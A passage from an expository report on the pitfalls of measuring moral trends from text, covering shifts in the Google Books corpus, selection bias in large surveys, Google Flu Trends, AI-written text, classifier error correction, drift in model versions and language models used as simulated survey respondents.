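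A growing share of science up to the 1970s, followed by a growing share of fiction, would make words like "good" and "evil" fall and rebound roughly as Wheeler and colleagues found. They reply that scientific reports should dilute all moral language, yet some kinds increased. But their loyalty words include "group", which scientists use often, so more science could have raised the average for loyalty. Nobody has shown that the mix of books explains the whole pattern. Their data also come from an older version of the corpus, in which the share of fiction may have grown differently.

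### The dispute over cognitive distortions

An open dispute over the mix of books began in 2021. *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, by Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, counted phrases that mark cognitive distortions in more than 14 million books in English, Spanish and German. Cognitive distortions are inaccurate and overly negative habits of thought that are common in depression, such as concluding from one setback that one is a failure. A panel that included therapists and linguists drew up the phrases. The English list has 241, including "everyone thinks" and "I am a", and an earlier study had found them more often in the language of people with depression.

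In American books, the phrases became rarer for most of the twentieth century until 1978, then became more common than they had been during the Great Depression or either world war. A similar surge began in Spanish books in 1984 and in German books in 2007. The paper compares the trend with 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases, whose use rose much less, and suggests that whole societies may have shifted towards the language of depression.

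In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) replied that Google had added more fiction since 2000. Novels are full of people talking about themselves and guessing what others think. They tested this explanation with a regression across words and found that the more typical a word was of fiction, the more its frequency had risen. They also showed that the trend in the distortion phrases closely matched that of the individual words in them.

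Broadstreet's blog post *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) explains why the mix of books in the corpus changed. Google got older books by scanning library shelves and newer ones through agreements with publishers. Many publishers sell reprints of old books, which is probably why "thou" and "thee" seemed to come back into use around 2016.

In *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) accept that the phrases they studied are about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall. They calculate that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. With fiction growing from 5% to 35% of the corpus, the formula above gives a rise of 14% to 25%, depending on which year the 43% refers to, so their figure is plausible. The surge hardly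 changed when they subtracted the fiction collection from the data.

Removing labelled fiction gives Bollen and colleagues their best evidence, because it makes it unlikely that such fiction alone caused the surge. Their comparison with random phrases is weaker, because random phrases aren't more common in fiction the way distortion phrases are. Removing novels also doesn't control for changes in the kinds of nonfiction in the library. Bollen and colleagues count "I am a" as a distortion even when the next words are "honorable person". That phrase would become more common in nonfiction if publishers supplied memoirs and self-help books where libraries had supplied committee reports.

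Scheffer, Bollen and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, perhaps unintentionally. They searched for the main patterns of change among the 5,000 most-used words and found one that reversed around 1980. The words that then became less common include "secretary", "district", "committee", "authorized" and the names of most months. They read this as a turn from a societal to a personal view, but it also looks a lot like the effect of having fewer official reports in the data.

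The claim that language has moved from rationality to intuition has good support from outside Google's book collection. The balance between rational and intuitive words followed a similar course in the *New York Times*, whose archive doesn't depend on what Google acquires. A newspaper's mix of sections also changes over 150 years, but probably not in step with Google's contracts. Studies of moral words would benefit from the same comparison. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* recommends an easier check, which is to repeat every analysis in the fiction collection alone.

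### When a large sample is worth 400 people

Social media can supply far more text than any library, and it's tempting to think that a sample of millions must be close to the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. In a random sample, ρ is zero apart from chance, but it usually isn't zero when people choose whether to take part.

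Meng's example is a poll on the 2016 US presidential election with 2.3 million respondents, about 1% of eligible voters. As Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains it, Trump voters are less likely to respond by just 0.001. Suppose the country is evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump voters respond compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Then ρ is −0.005, and the formula gives

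−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

so the poll puts Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million people is under 0.07 points, and the poll misses by more than 35 times that.

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error above gives the size of random sample that would do as well:

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

This poll has an effective sample size of about 400. The other 99.98% of the respondents add only false confidence, which Meng says grows with the amount of data.

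Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States had the same problem, and researchers could later measure its size against official records. A survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, it put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week was 14 points too high. A much smaller Axios-Ipsos poll was only about 5 points too high, according to *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding*.

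A correlation of only about 0.01 between answering the survey and being vaccinated is enough to produce the 17-point error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India, a Facebook-based survey of about 25,000 people and a designed survey of about 2,700. The larger survey was off by an average of 37 points and the smaller by 14.

The Carnegie Mellon team objected in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) that they had built their survey to detect changes, not levels, and that a constant bias cancels out when researchers compare one week with the next. They added that some of the error may come from people misreporting their vaccinations, which Meng's formula counts as bias in who took part. They calculated that by summer 2021 their survey ranked the states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of 15,000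 to 20,000 people would have.

This defence is fair, and it matters here because a claim of moral decline is a claim about change. But it requires the bias to stay constant, and in this case it didn't entirely. Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani report high correlations over time between their estimates and the official figures, but their measure depends only on the order of the values. Since the share of people who have had a first dose hardly ever falls, almost any rising series would score well. The team advised users to rely on constant bias over "relatively short periods of time", but moral trends run over decades.

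A monitor of social media posts has the same difficulty with less information. Suppose it reads posts from 20 million of a country's 200 million adults, and the correlation between posting and condemning some practice is 0.05. If half of all adults condemn the practice, the monitor's estimate will be off by 7.5 percentage points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of 44 people. Most posts also come from a minority of users. Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by American adults. If those users move to another platform, the country's moral language will suddenly appear to change.

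### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an automated population measure that failed after early success. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Engineers compared the frequency of 50 million search terms with past government counts of such visits and kept the few dozen terms that matched best. The estimates were ready about two weeks before the official figures.

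Google revised its flu-tracking system after it missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues reported that the revised system overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the official one.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first was that Google had 50 million search terms to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some terms were bound to fit by chance, and others followed winter rather than flu. The second was that Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both features probably led healthy or mildly ill people to search for flu. This is instrument drift, a change in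 how a measuring tool behaves that can look like a change in society. Alarming news coverage may also have led more healthy people to search for flu.

Google's engineers had no reason to consult the flu team before they improved the search page, and a platform that changes how it ranks posts won't consult the makers of a moral index either. If the platform starts promoting angry posts because they keep people reading, users will see more condemnation and may write more of it to get attention. The index would then show a more censorious public. With flu, the government's count of doctor visits exposed the error within weeks, and a forecast based on slightly outdated government figures was more accurate than Google's. No comparable count exists for morals, so a similar error could persist for years.

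Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Lazer and colleagues thought search data had some use, since a model that combined them with official figures did better than either alone.

### Text that people did not write

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, language models have written a growing share of public text, in whole or in part. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies by late 2024, and up to 24% in corporate press releases. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and classed about 9% as at least partly AI-written. At three leading national papers, opinion pieces were about six times as likely as news articles to contain such text. People argue about right and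 wrong in opinion pieces, so these would supply much of the material for a moral classifier. Many more people use language models now than when those texts appeared, so the present shares are probably higher.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found that words such as "delves" and "underscores" had become far more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier trends predicted. They inferred that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. A study that treated the new vocabulary as evidence of how scientists think would have been measuring word choices made by a few companies' software.

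The effect on a moral series follows from the same averaging as with fiction. If a share a of texts comes from AI, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

Suppose 10% of comments by people contain an insult, compared with 1% of comments by AI, because developers train their models to be polite. If the AI share of comments rises from 0 to 30%, the measured rate of insults falls from 10% to 7.3%, even though people are as rude as before. A monitor would wrongly show that people had become kinder.

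To solve the equation for the human rate, the makers of the monitor would need to know a, the share of comments that came from AI. An estimate of 20% would imply that the human rate had fallen to 8.9%, while an estimate of 40% would imply that it had risen to 11.5%. Errors in the AI detector could therefore reverse the apparent trend, in addition to any errors made by the moral classifier. The AI rate would also shift with each new model, so the series could jump on the day a company released an update.

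Much of this text mixes human and AI writing, so it is less clear what share of it counts as AI. A man who asks a chatbot to polish an angry letter to his landlord still holds the opinion in it, but the chatbot may have removed the anger. If so, a classifier that counts harsh words would miss the anger, though one that detects which side he takes would probably still be correct. A single operator who generates 10,000 posts, however, adds at most one person's values to the data.

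Archives from before late 2022 contain little text written by language models, so they are a useful baseline. For later years, researchers could recruit a representative panel of people who agree to share what they write and to say which parts a model wrote. Researchers would then know who was in the sample and could count each person once. A panel would cost far more than collecting posts from a platform, and researchers would still have to watch for participants who didn't admit to using a model, much as survey researchers now do for AI-completed questionnaires.

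## Turning classifier labels into a population trend

Even if the texts come from the right people, the accuracy of a trend based on classifier labels depends on the classifier's error rates. Constant error rates do limited harm, but rates that change from year to year can produce a trend even when the population hasn't changed. A short formula shows how large this false trend can be.

### How labelling errors enter the rate

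Let p be the prevalence, here the true share of posts that express contempt for other people. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of those posts that the classifier flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of real cases, which make up Se × p of all posts, and false alarms, which make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The observed rate q is therefore

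q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

In a hypothetical country, 10% of posts express contempt every year. At first the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 11.5% of posts, 7% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. Ten years later its specificity has fallen to 0.90, perhaps because more friends insult each other as a joke. It now flags 16% of posts, 7% correctly and 9% wrongly. The measured rate of contempt has risen by 39%, although the true rate has not changed.

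A five-point slip has this large an effect because most posts don't belong to the category, and any of them can be wrongly flagged. The effect is larger for rarer categories. If only 2% of posts expressed contempt, the same slip would produce an apparent rise of 78%.

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the classifier understates real change:

change in q = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in p

With the first year's error rates, the multiplier is 0.65. If contempt really doubled from 10% to 20% of posts, the observed rate would rise by only 57%, from 11.5% to 18%.

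### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true prevalence:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to labels from language models, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. In the invented country, the correction gives 0.065/0.65 for the first year and 0.06/0.60 for the last. Both equal 10%, so the false rise disappears.

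The apparent rise disappears only because the second calculation uses the new specificity. An analyst who kept using the old one would get 0.11/0.65, or 16.9%, and report a rise of 69%, which is a larger error than making no correction.

Researchers often have to assume constant error rates because they have so few human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. It estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs, then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption that the rates hold for all of these pairs as a limitation.

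The estimates of sensitivity and specificity have margins of error too. If a researcher estimates a specificity of 0.95 from 200 posts that aren't cases, the margin of error is about 3 points. The correction multiplies that error by (1 − p)/(Se + Sp − 1), which is 1.4 in the invented country, so the corrected prevalence of 10% is uncertain by about 4 points from this source alone. For a poor classifier with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.80, the multiplier is 4.5. The correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). When it is zero, the classifier flags cases and non-cases equally often, and its labels contain no information about prevalence.

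Published margins of error may leave out uncertainty about the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods treat these values as known, and Rogan and Gladen's own method, which doesn't, performs poorly.

### Six decades of song lyrics

In June 2026, researchers at Queen Mary University of London reported that popular songs had become morally darker, after running a classifier on more than 380,000 songs in English. Most came from the WASABI database and dated from 1960 to 2010, and about 5,500 came from Billboard's year-end charts between 1960 and 2023. The university's *From virtue to vice* (2026) suggests that music may be a "powerful cultural barometer".

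The classifier uses the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, with a virtue and a vice for each foundation. *Pop music lyrics have become more rebellious and less empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the WASABI songs, degradation (the opposite of purity) rose by 52%, harm by 49% and cheating by 48%, while care fell by 24%. Among the chart songs, cheating rose by 70%.

These percentages describe probability scores, not counts of songs. The classifier gives every song a score for each category, and the average score follows the same formula as the observed rate:

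average score = m₁p + m₀(1 − p)

where m₁ is the average score of songs that have the theme and m₀ is the average score of songs that don't. A rise of 52% could mean that more songs are about degradation, or that the classifier has become more suspicious of songs that aren't. Neither account gives the scores themselves, so the rise could be from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%.

Some of the same researchers had compared three versions of a fine-tuned BERT classifier two years earlier, in *Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024). One version was trained on about 36,000 social media posts, another on 2,721 song lyrics that GPT-4 had written in the style of well-known artists, and the third on both. The table shows their F1 scores (1 is perfect) beside the trends reported in 2026.

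| Category | Reported trend | F1, social media version | F1, GPT-4 lyrics version | F1, combined version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degradation | +52% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Harm | +49% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Cheating | +48% | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Care | −24% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten categories | | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The 2024 paper's headline score of 0.80 is a weighted F1, which mostly reflects how well the classifier handles songs without the theme. The largest trend, for degradation, therefore has much weaker support than the trends for harm and care.

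The test set was also small. Two people, one of them the lead author, labelled 200 songs between them and agreed closely on the 50 that both labelled. The paper reports 18 songs from the 1960s and 1970s, 78 from the 1980s and 1990s, and 116 from later years. These add up to 212, not 200, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but in any case the test included very few songs from the first two decades of the trend.

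Such a test could miss a change in classifier accuracy large enough to create a false trend. If 10% of songs were about degradation, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.88 would have an F1 of 0.32 and flag 14.8% of songs. If its specificity were just under 0.80 for recent songs, it would flag 22.5% of those, a rise of 52% with no change in the songs' themes. About 16 of the 18 early songs would not be about degradation, and a specificity estimate based on 16 songs has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, twice the drop in specificity that would cause this false rise.

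This calculation shows only that such an error is possible. The reported rise could also be smaller than the real one, as it would be if the classifier made the same mistakes on songs from every decade.

Neither the university nor Dolan says which version of the classifier produced the 2026 results, or mentions a test of its accuracy by decade. Dolan reports that the team has put the model online as "MoralBERTApp", but the name doesn't show which version it is. MoralBERT was the 2024 name for the social media version, while the team called the combined version "MoralBERT SL". The version matters for cheating, where F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.52 between versions. The researchers presumably ran one version on all the songs, in which case a software update can't explain the trend. The greater risk is that one unchanged model labels the same idea differently in the slang of 1965 and the slang of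 2005.

The trend has some support from the chart songs, which show the same general pattern, and from separate word lists for emotions, which show more anger and disgust. Those lists aren't a fully independent check, because harsher vocabulary would affect them much as it affects the classifier. Lyrics probably did become darker, but the size of the change in degradation and cheating is very uncertain. Some of the change may also come from a changing mix of genres, since the classifier detected harm and degradation especially readily in metal.

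The researchers are fairly careful about what the trend means. Charalampos Saitis, the senior author, told Dolan that the work "describes what songs express, not what listeners believe". Preniqi says the patterns depend on genre and "shock-factor", among other things. The team also acknowledges that irony, slang and metaphor can cause the model to misclassify lyrics, that WASABI has few songs from after 2010, and that the data cover only English lyrics.

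### Checking a random sample from every period

The most direct remedy for lyrics, as for other old texts, is to have people label a random sample from each decade. Estimating a specificity near 0.88 to within two percentage points would take about 1,000 non-cases per decade. The annotators should receive songs from all decades in random order and without dates. Otherwise, if they become stricter as they work, the change in their standards could look like a change in the songs.

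Reusing last year's error rates requires less labelling and sometimes works. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues estimated how many of the particles photographed by an underwater camera in 2014 were plankton. They took the classifier's error rates from 421,238 labelled images from 2013, and the resulting interval contained the true figure. This method works only if plankton look the same in both years, though how common they are can change. That assumption is reasonable for plankton but poor for insults, which change with fashion.

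With a fresh random sample, researchers don't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. The basic version of prediction-powered inference corrects an average in one step:

estimate = average machine label on all texts − average of (machine label − human label) on the checked sample

For example, a classifier flags 16% of 100,000 posts. People check a random 1,000 of those 100,000 posts and mark 99 as real cases, while the classifier flagged 158 of them. The classifier overcounted by 5.9 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 16 − 5.9, or 10.1%. This correction works even if the classifier is very inaccurate and its errors differ from last year's, because the sample measures this year's errors.

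The method corrects the bias, but a mediocre classifier adds little information. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the margin of error in this example is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 points using the 1,000 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the margin to 1.6 points by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. The 100,000 machine labels then add about as much precision as 320 extra human labels.

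Better classifiers save more human labeling. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. In a test on health insurance data, the method reduced the number of labels needed from 6,653 to 5,569.

Measuring a trend also takes more labels than making a single estimate, because both years have a margin of error. With 1,000 labels a year and the improved method, the margin of error for the change between two years is about 2.3 points. If the starting rate is 10%, a rise or fall of less than about a quarter of that rate could be chance. Cutting the margin to one point would take around 5,200 labels a year.

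### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to sample some texts more heavily than others, for instance because few songs survive from the 1960s. Design-based supervised learning allows this as long as they know each text's chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace the label of every text with

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

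Here g is a prediction of the expert's label based on the machine label and other information, π is the probability that the text goes to an expert, R is 1 if it went and 0 if it didn't, and Y is the expert's label.

If a song has a prediction of 0.3 and doesn't go to an expert, its value is 0.3. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and an expert says the theme is present, its value is 0.3 + 100 × 0.7, or 70.3. If the expert says the theme is absent, the value is −29.7. These values make no sense for single songs, but each checked song represents 100 similar ones, so the errors in the predictions cancel out on average, however bad the predictions are. Researchers can then estimate the trend with an ordinary regression of these values on the year of release.

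Egami and colleagues tested the correction on existing datasets with a language model's labels. On a misinformation task, the model was right 77.6% of the time, which many researchers would consider good enough. Without the correction, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed the bias, and the interval contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

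The method assumes that the whole collection is available when researchers draw the sample, as it is with an archive of old songs. To monitor posts that arrive every day, researchers would have to keep drawing new samples and paying experts to label them.

It also treats the experts' labels as correct. For cases where that is doubtful, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a review step. Ordinary annotators label the sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it, with a higher chance of reviewing texts on which the annotators disagreed. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions. They define the true label as the one that the review procedure would produce. That is probably the best definition available for a moral category, but it means that the corrected trend still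 depends on the reviewers' standard.

Correction also makes real changes harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 13 million labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 social science hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, they found effects that didn't exist about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the expected level but increased the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

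Baumann and colleagues also found that deliberate manipulation is easy. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, they could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Someone who wanted to show moral decline could try prompts until they got that result, so the makers of a moral index should publish their choice of model and prompt before they see any results.

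### When the scoring model changes

A commercial model can change partway through a time series. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 50 that use it to measure online discourse. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes, and users could not keep an old version.

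Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used the service to rescore about 99,000 text fragments more than two years after they were first scored. The number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A researcher who scored new posts each year without rescoring the old ones could have mistaken this change in the service's scoring for a large decline in toxic posts.

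The fall would probably be smaller for ordinary text. A quarter of the collection's sentences were chosen because the old version gave them very high scores, and almost any different version would score them lower on average. But the update also changed comparisons between language models. In a ranking of 37 models by how often they produced toxic text, one moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Newer language models can differ even more between versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On a random sample of 183 papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released that February. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap. Yet the two versions' rankings of another 57 papers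 had a correlation of 0.73.

If moral labels behave similarly, a monitor could still use one model version to compare towns in the same month, but its national trend would jump whenever the version changed. The drift may be smaller for narrower questions, since reviewing a paper calls for an overall verdict. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports that when researchers repeated 14 labelling tasks with GPT-4 after six months, accuracy changed by only 0.007.

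Two versions of a classifier with similar accuracy can still produce different trends. In the invented country, the original classifier labels 92.5% of posts correctly. A new version with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.928 would also label 92.5% correctly, but would flag 15.5% of posts instead of 11.5%. In a small real example from *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly before an update and a different set of 7 correctly after it.

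Researchers can guard against such jumps by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled texts and rescoring it after every update, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. They should compare both the share of texts flagged and the agreement with the human labels.

Researchers are safer using a model whose files they can store and run themselves. Choosing a dated version of a commercial model protects them less. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, though this is a single small case. Companies also withdraw old models. Perspective API will stop after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition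 Period*, and after that nobody will be able to score an old archive and new posts with the same version of it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will at least be able to compare a replacement with it.

When researchers have to change models, they can run the new version on the entire archive, or run both versions on the same texts for a year and measure the difference. Neither step corrects for changes in language. A model frozen in 2026 won't have been trained on the slang of 2036, and its error rates will shift, so people will still have to label a new random sample every year.

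## Language models as substitutes for survey respondents

The World Values Survey returns to a country only every few years, and interviews are expensive. A language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds, so some researchers have tried using models in place of people. If this worked, an automated system could track a country's values from week to week without interviewing anyone.

### From a profile to a percentage

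In the basic procedure, a researcher briefly describes a person, such as a 45-year-old woman from Ghana with secondary schooling, and tells a model to answer a survey question as that person would. The researcher repeats this with many profiles that together resemble the population, then compares the distribution of the model's answers with that of real respondents' answers.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) describe people by their values instead of their age or schooling. They took World Values Survey respondents from ten countries, including Moldova, Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the United Kingdom, and turned each person's answers to the survey's core value questions into sentences. Twelve models then answered 35 other questions as if they were these people, including whether divorce, bribery and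 cheating on taxes can be justified.

The error is the gap between the predicted and the real national average, as a share of the answer scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, a prediction of 5.9 against a real average of 5.0 is an error of 0.10. For most combinations of model and country, value descriptions gave smaller errors than demographic profiles or the country's name alone. The improvement was largest for countries that appear rarely in training data, such as Ghana.

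The simulated answers still varied much less than real ones, so Abels and colleagues spread them out with the formula

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

where pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is that option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the adjusted probability. A "temperature" T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β then tilts it back so that the average stays the same. For example, if a model gives four options 4%, 16%, 64% and 16%, the average answer is 2.92. Flattening with T = 2 gives 11%, 22%, 44% and 22%, which lowers the average to 2.78. The tilt changes this to 8%, 19%, 46% and 27%, and the average is 2.92 again.

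This calibration brought the variety of answers much closer to that of real people. But the profiles came from people who had already taken the survey, and the researchers chose T using real answers to the other questions. The method therefore requires an existing survey, which it can extend to new questions.

### How many people a model is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would do equally well:

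r = V / G

where G is the model's average squared error and V is the average variance of one person's answer. On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 people. The best was Claude Fable 5.2. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points, which is more than any of the five falls in moral acceptance that Gallup reported for 2026.

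The models did somewhat better on 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, after every model had finished training, and were worth 7 to 49 people. This is probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

Using several models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were only as informative as 25 human respondents. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

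### Too little disagreement

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared language models with individual respondents in twelve countries on six World Values Survey questions. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on survey data, gave the same answer as the respondent 57.9% of the time. The standard deviation of its answers was half that of the real answers, and for Nigeria it was 11%. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, so a model can improve its individual accuracy by ignoring the differences between people in a country.

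Sampling the model's answers more randomly, at a temperature of 1, raised their standard deviation only from 0.50 to 0.51 times the human one. Much of the loss of variation seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One raw model's answers had 1.22 times the human standard deviation, and the first stage of that training cut this to 0.59 times.

For moral questions, the spread of answers can matter as much as the average. If half a country rates abortion 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 5, the same as in a country where everyone answers 5. A simulation that understates how much opinions vary would fail to show a society splitting into hostile groups.

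### Uneven fit and sensitivity to wording

Models also fit some populations better than others. Even the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was equivalent to only 13 to 17 human respondents on the African and Latin American surveys. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) put 94 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4o in 21 combinations of country and language. Its error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text online as for those with the most.

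That ratio may be exaggerated, because an answer counted as wrong if it missed the real average by at least half of that average. Where the real average is 2, a miss of one point is an error, but where it is 8, the miss has to be four points. Answers are therefore more easily counted as wrong for countries where most people choose low numbers.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* and found the smallest errors for Iran and the largest for Thailand. Japan and South Korea were among the five worst, although both have plenty of text online.

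How a researcher phrases the prompt also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt, using 101 survey questions and 13 country-language pairs. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, the distance started at about 0.34. Saying that the user came from the country reduced it by 0.007, asking the model to play a person from there reduced it by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it by 0.073. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three methods worked about equally well.

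Small changes of wording seem to affect models' answers less than they used to. Models such as Google's PaLM, from 2022, answered differently depending on whether they were asked how important or how unimportant religion was. In response, Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, built a "World Values Benchmark" that averages a model's answers over several paraphrases of each survey question. Abels and colleagues, working with current models, found that rewording their instructions had only a modest effect.

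### Why change is harder to predict

A model has no information about events after its training data end unless somebody supplies it. Surveys from before that date may be in the training data, in which case the model can repeat a result instead of predicting it. Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which researchers cite very often, but to only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. This difference strongly suggests that the model was recalling General Social Survey results from its training data.

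Calibration doesn't solve this, because it corrects for a model's past errors. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people accepted divorce in 2022 and a model predicted 68%, so researchers subtract 8 points from its predictions. By 2026 acceptance has fallen to 52%, but the model still predicts 68%. The corrected figure is still 60%, so the monitor shows no change. Researchers would need new interviews to learn that the correction should now be 16 points.

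Daryani and colleagues tested how well language models reproduce change that surveys have already recorded. They used World Values Survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023 to place each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, but on average the placements best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

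When the prompts named the year, the models moved countries in roughly the right direction but not far enough. In the ten countries that had moved steadily one way, the typical model reproduced between 45% and 68% of the actual change. Six other countries had reversed direction. Four models were tested on these six countries, and they reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases. A system for monitoring moral decline would need to detect such reversals, and the models missed most of them even though the survey results had probably been public before training.

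*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, leads to a similar conclusion with single questions. It pairs answers to the same question in the same country in two different years, with 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. Some of the changes are large. The share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018.

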